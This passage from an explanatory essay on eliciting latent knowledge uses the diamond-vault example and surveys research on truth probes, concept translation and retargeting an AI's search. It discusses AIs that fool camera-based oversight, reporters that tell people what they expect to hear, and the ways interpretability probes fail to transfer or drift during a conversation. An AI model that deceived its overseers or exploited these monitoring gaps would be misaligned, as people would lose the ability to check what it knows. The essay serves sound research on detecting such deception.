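| A thief swaps the diamond for a fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people would get the answer wrong. If the training data includes such a case with the wrong label, training will favour the human simulator.

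Better data helps only up to a point. Someone could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the videos correctly. A reporter that imitates a naive viewer would fail on these videos, but one that imitates a very careful viewer could still pass. AI assistants could teach people more, and the reporter could then imitate a better-informed person, but it would still miss a theft that relied on physics no person understood.

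### Translating a goal into a new model

A direct translator is a function from the AI's states to the states people think in. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to construct such a function when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent senses, because people care about the world itself and the agent might manipulate its sensory signal instead of controlling the temperature, much as the vault's system might deceive the camera.

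In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for one function from the new cells to the old ones and another from the old cells to the new ones. To score a pair of functions, it translates a state into the other model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the first model predicts directly. It also checks that both models predict the same observations. A simple search matched the new end cells to the old end cells, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matched the new middle cell to the old second or third cell with a probability of about one half each. The agent should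 therefore still go to the right end.

A different goal would translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, it would now give the fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. The second and fourth cells look alike, but each is one step from a different end, so the agent can tell them apart by moving. The middle cell is two steps from both ends, and nothing in the old model corresponds to that. So translation is reliable for concepts that make a clear difference to what the agent can observe or do, and vague for others.

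De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also requires both models to use the same sensors and actions. Someone has to write down both models, and nobody has done that for the model of the world in a person's head.

For the diamond, four things have to go right:

| Step | What it means in the vault |
|---|---|
| The concept is present | The predictor's internal activity determines whether the diamond is in the room |
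| People can locate it | Someone finds the function that reads this off |
| People can check the match | Users can tell this function from one that reads off what the camera shows |
| The match survives new situations | The function still works for unfamiliar plans and after further training |

### Is the concept present?

The natural latent theorem helps with the first step. Suppose two cameras photograph the pedestal, and the AI and its users make the same predictions about the pictures. If either picture alone determines a human concept, and the AI's latents account for everything the pictures have in common, then the concept is a function of the AI's latents.

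However, the theorem does not guarantee that the AI's latents distinguish a real diamond from a fake. Suppose that both cameras nearly always show a diamond, and that 1% of the time it is a fake that fools them both. A picture then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the real diamond is there. The theorem allows up to twice that, about 0.16 bits, for someone who knows the AI's latents, so an AI whose model made no distinction between real diamonds and fakes would meet the condition. The theorem does cover whether the pictures show a diamond, because the pictures determine that exactly. To cover the diamond itself, the observations would have to include something that exposes a fake, such as a jeweller's test.

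The theorem also doesn't provide the function. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible "in principle", but that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. If the relevant part of the AI's state had only 40 yes-or-no variables, it would have about a trillion possible values, so a million labelled examples would leave nearly all of them unlabelled. The function may also take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10^13 variables, where almost any question could require consulting a great many of them.

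Experiments give more direct evidence that an AI can contain human concepts. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be estimated accurately from the network's activity. This is good evidence that networks can acquire human concepts without copying people, although AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and goal.

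In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the particle model. Walrus is a network that predicts how simulated fluids and other physical systems will change. Its data are numbers on a grid, with no labels marking where a vortex begins or ends. The researchers averaged the network's activations for flows with vortices, then subtracted the average for smooth flows. Adding the result to the network's activations produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from a swirling one. Removal alone would have been weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, and suppressing all change would also have kept the flow smooth.

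Like a diamond, a vortex is a large-scale pattern that doesn't appear in the low-level description. But Fear and colleagues don't know whether the altered network simulates a physically possible flow or only makes its output look more like a flow with a vortex.

### Locating the concept

Fear and colleagues could find the vortex direction because they already had examples with and without vortices. Probes rely on labelled examples in the same way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes still usually recovered the correct answer, especially on the middle layers. These probes behaved like direct translators, which shows that training doesn't always produce a human simulator. But the researchers knew the correct answers and had created the errors with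 a simple cue.

Where people can't label the important cases, they might instead penalize complex reporters. This should favour a direct translator over a human simulator, at least if the predictor has something like its own concept of a diamond. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people interpret videos, while the translator needs only to encode how the predictor represents a diamond. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help most here, because if it is true of diamonds, the translator can be short.

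If it isn't true, the penalty can favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a series of predictors that model the world as solid objects, then as molecules, atoms and finally fields. At each stage the translation back to people and diamonds may get longer while the human simulator stays the same size, until the simulator is the simpler of the two. They don't consider this mismatch in physics very likely, and worry more about messy internal concepts that people wouldn't recognize as abstractions.

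Another idea is to penalize reporters that wait until the predictor has finished computing the video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed what people will notice. But suppose a robber first rigs the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, that is enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers at this point to avoid the penalty will be wrong if the robber takes the diamond. Christiano and colleagues found a similar counterexample to each of the simple penalties they tried.

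### What a representation is about

The same evidence fits both reporters' claims, "the diamond is in the room" and "the room looks as if it has a diamond in it". Philosophers call a general version of this the disjunction problem, a name that comes from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light", so someone who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. The causal chain raises a similar question. The dog reflects light, which forms an image in the eye, so the state could represent the dog, the light or the image.

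In July 2026 Landau and Keren argued that similarity scores can't resolve this problem, because they don't determine what either network represents or what would count as an error. In the vault, two predictors might each have a state that is active whenever the camera shows a diamond. The two states could match on every picture, yet neither would reveal a swap.

Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does within the system. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and in animals this function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment poses a difficulty for these theories. In it, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a person. The copy's brain works normally but has no evolutionary history. Neural networks have no such history either. Nicholas Shea answers that a state can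 also acquire a function when the system learns from success and failure. What the state represents then depends partly on the later processes that use it, so researchers have to trace how a network uses its states in particular tasks.

In the vault example, researchers could change the state that is supposed to stand for the diamond and see which other predictions change. If the predictor then predicts that a jeweller's test will fail and that a stolen diamond will appear on the market, the state is plausibly about the diamond, whereas if only the predicted picture changes, the state is probably about the picture. This experiment requires a predictor that predicts more than pictures. If its training rewards only accurate pictures, one could argue that the function of every state inside it is to predict what the camera will show.

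In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for truth in language models detect what is true or what the user expects to hear, which usually coincide. To separate the two, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user would expect false statements. Each probe's score was how often it ranked an expected statement above an unexpected one. A probe for literal truth should score close to 0, and a probe for the user's expectations close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, so they weren't reliably detecting either.

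### Do probes work in new situations?

Truth is a natural concept to look for, because researchers could use a reliable probe for it to answer questions about diamonds or anything else. They have also tested it more thoroughly in new situations than any other concept.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements about cities and then tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of a 32-layer Llama model, the probes were almost perfect on the simple statements and almost perfectly wrong on the negated ones. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would give exactly this result:

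| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both sorts of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early layers mainly reflect surface features and that a more general direction for truth forms later. Even then, transfer got worse when a statement took several steps to judge, as in arithmetic or counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the direction and sometimes improved transfer.

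More capable models seem to have more general truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested six topics and found that probes transferred on none for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is encouraging, but the transfer was between statements and their negations on the same topics. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on an entirely different one, although some pairs of tasks did better. The three models it tested were all fairly small.

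Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, ranging from definitions to facts about fictional worlds. But the probes could barely detect when a model changed its answer to please a user. The researchers created these cases by asking a model science and mathematics questions, then asking again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer.

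A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on every one of them, so the model did contain a general direction that the narrower probes had missed. This is weaker evidence that people can find such a direction when they need it, because training the probe required labelled examples of models giving in to users, and the vault's users have no labelled examples of thefts that nobody can detect. The general direction also may not have much influence on the model's answers. Pushing activations along it made answers slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

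Further training can weaken a match between a human concept and what is found inside an AI. In the basic version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please a user. After the developers trained the model to act as an assistant, the score was 0.62. Anyone using a probe would therefore have to check it again after each round of training.

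A probe may even stop working during a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked for a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They told the model it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the wrong answers lay on the side where the correct ones had been. They then fitted another direction that worked both normally and on opposite day.

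Next they replayed a conversation in which an AI gradually came to describe itself as conscious. Answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct side, but answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) switched sides, so the AI's claims to have experiences now counted as factual. The same happened in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, even though Gemma hadn't written the AI's part of either conversation. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to the role that the conversation suggests. If so, the direction may reflect what is true for the character the model is playing, and someone who fitted a probe at the start of a conversation could misread its results later.

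Developers run into related problems in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations that differ from their training examples.

Truth may be an unusually hard concept to locate because it applies to every kind of statement. More specific concepts sometimes transfer better. Fear and colleagues took their vortex and speed directions from one kind of fluid flow and found that these directions also changed simulations of other physical systems. The presence of a diamond is probably more like a vortex than like truth in this respect. But none of these experiments included a system searching for plans that people would misjudge, and such a search could lead to the situations where a probe fails.

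### Directing an AI by its own concepts

Wentworth wants to use an AI's concepts to direct it as well as to question it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* proposes first understanding abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. People would then look for a good goal among those concepts and "retarget the search", which means making the part of the AI that searches for plans aim at that goal. In the vault, they would replace "the camera shows a diamond" with "the diamond is in the room", and the AI would gain nothing by faking the camera image. But if they picked a concept that usually, but not always, matched the diamond being in the room, the AI would look for plans that satisfied that concept, including ones where the diamond was gone.

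One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work. This matters here because these are among the concepts people care about most. The reader added that what people value also changes as they learn and reflect, in ways that may depend on the design of their minds. The goal would then have to be something like "what people would want after careful reflection", and the reader doubted that an AI would form this concept without being taught it.

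Part of this worry seems too pessimistic for an AI that learns from human writing. Xu and colleagues found that language models already come close to people's ratings of words on emotional features. Modeling what people love and laugh at would also help an AI predict them. Another reader argued that a mind more like ours would be more likely to have such a concept, but that this wouldn't make us more likely to be able to point to it. On this view the difficulty is the same as for the diamond, since people still have to locate the concept and check it.

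For humour, the difference between a direct translator and a human simulator nearly disappears. Whether a joke is funny depends largely on how people react to it, so predicting their reaction comes close to determining whether it is funny. Love is different because someone can appear to love another person without loving them. Values are harder still because what people would approve of today may differ from what they would approve of if they understood more.

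Christiano and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking only straightforward questions about concrete things, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that honest answers to such questions may be enough to use even a very powerful AI safely. If they are right, people don't have to find their deepest values inside the AI.

A separate objection is that a mind may not store its goal in a single place. One reader argued that values are spread messily across a mind, so no small change could replace them with a precise new goal. A defender of the plan replied that people can easily imagine having different goals and can plan for them nearly as well as for their own. People also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, so their ability to plan must work for many different goals.

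The critic accepted this for periods of about ten minutes, but not for years, and gave the example of a clever person alone on an island for 50 years. The critic asked what small change to the person's brain would make them spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would wonder why they were working on it. Removing the tendency to ask such questions would probably also damage their ability to solve the problem, because mathematicians need to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing. The exchange suggests that redirecting a search for one short task is much more plausible than giving a mind a new permanent goal. The exchange also rests on the assumption that an AI will have a general search process, which some alignment researchers doubt because searching through a huge number of plans takes far more computing power than using rules of thumb.

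### Can people learn a machine's concepts?

If an AI uses a concept that people lack, people could try to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves in new positions. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

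Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

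Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later, which would otherwise have lost. Chess players know each of these ideas, but combining them goes against their usual principles.

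The study shows that people can learn something from a machine's concepts without having words for them. It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's moves may only have encouraged them to look for stranger ideas. They ruled this out for the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on unrelated positions, but they did not run that comparison with the grandmasters. There were also only about four new puzzles per concept, so a grandmaster could have learned a slightly different concept that happened to suggest the same moves.

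Checking is also unusually easy in chess, because anyone can compare a player's move with AlphaZero's. In the vault, nobody has the correct answers for thefts that people can't detect. Teaching may also be too slow. Christiano and colleagues point out that training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far fewer resources than training one to explain to people why they fold that way. If that is generally true, people will be able to learn only some of the concepts that a powerful AI uses, and will have to rely on translation for the rest.
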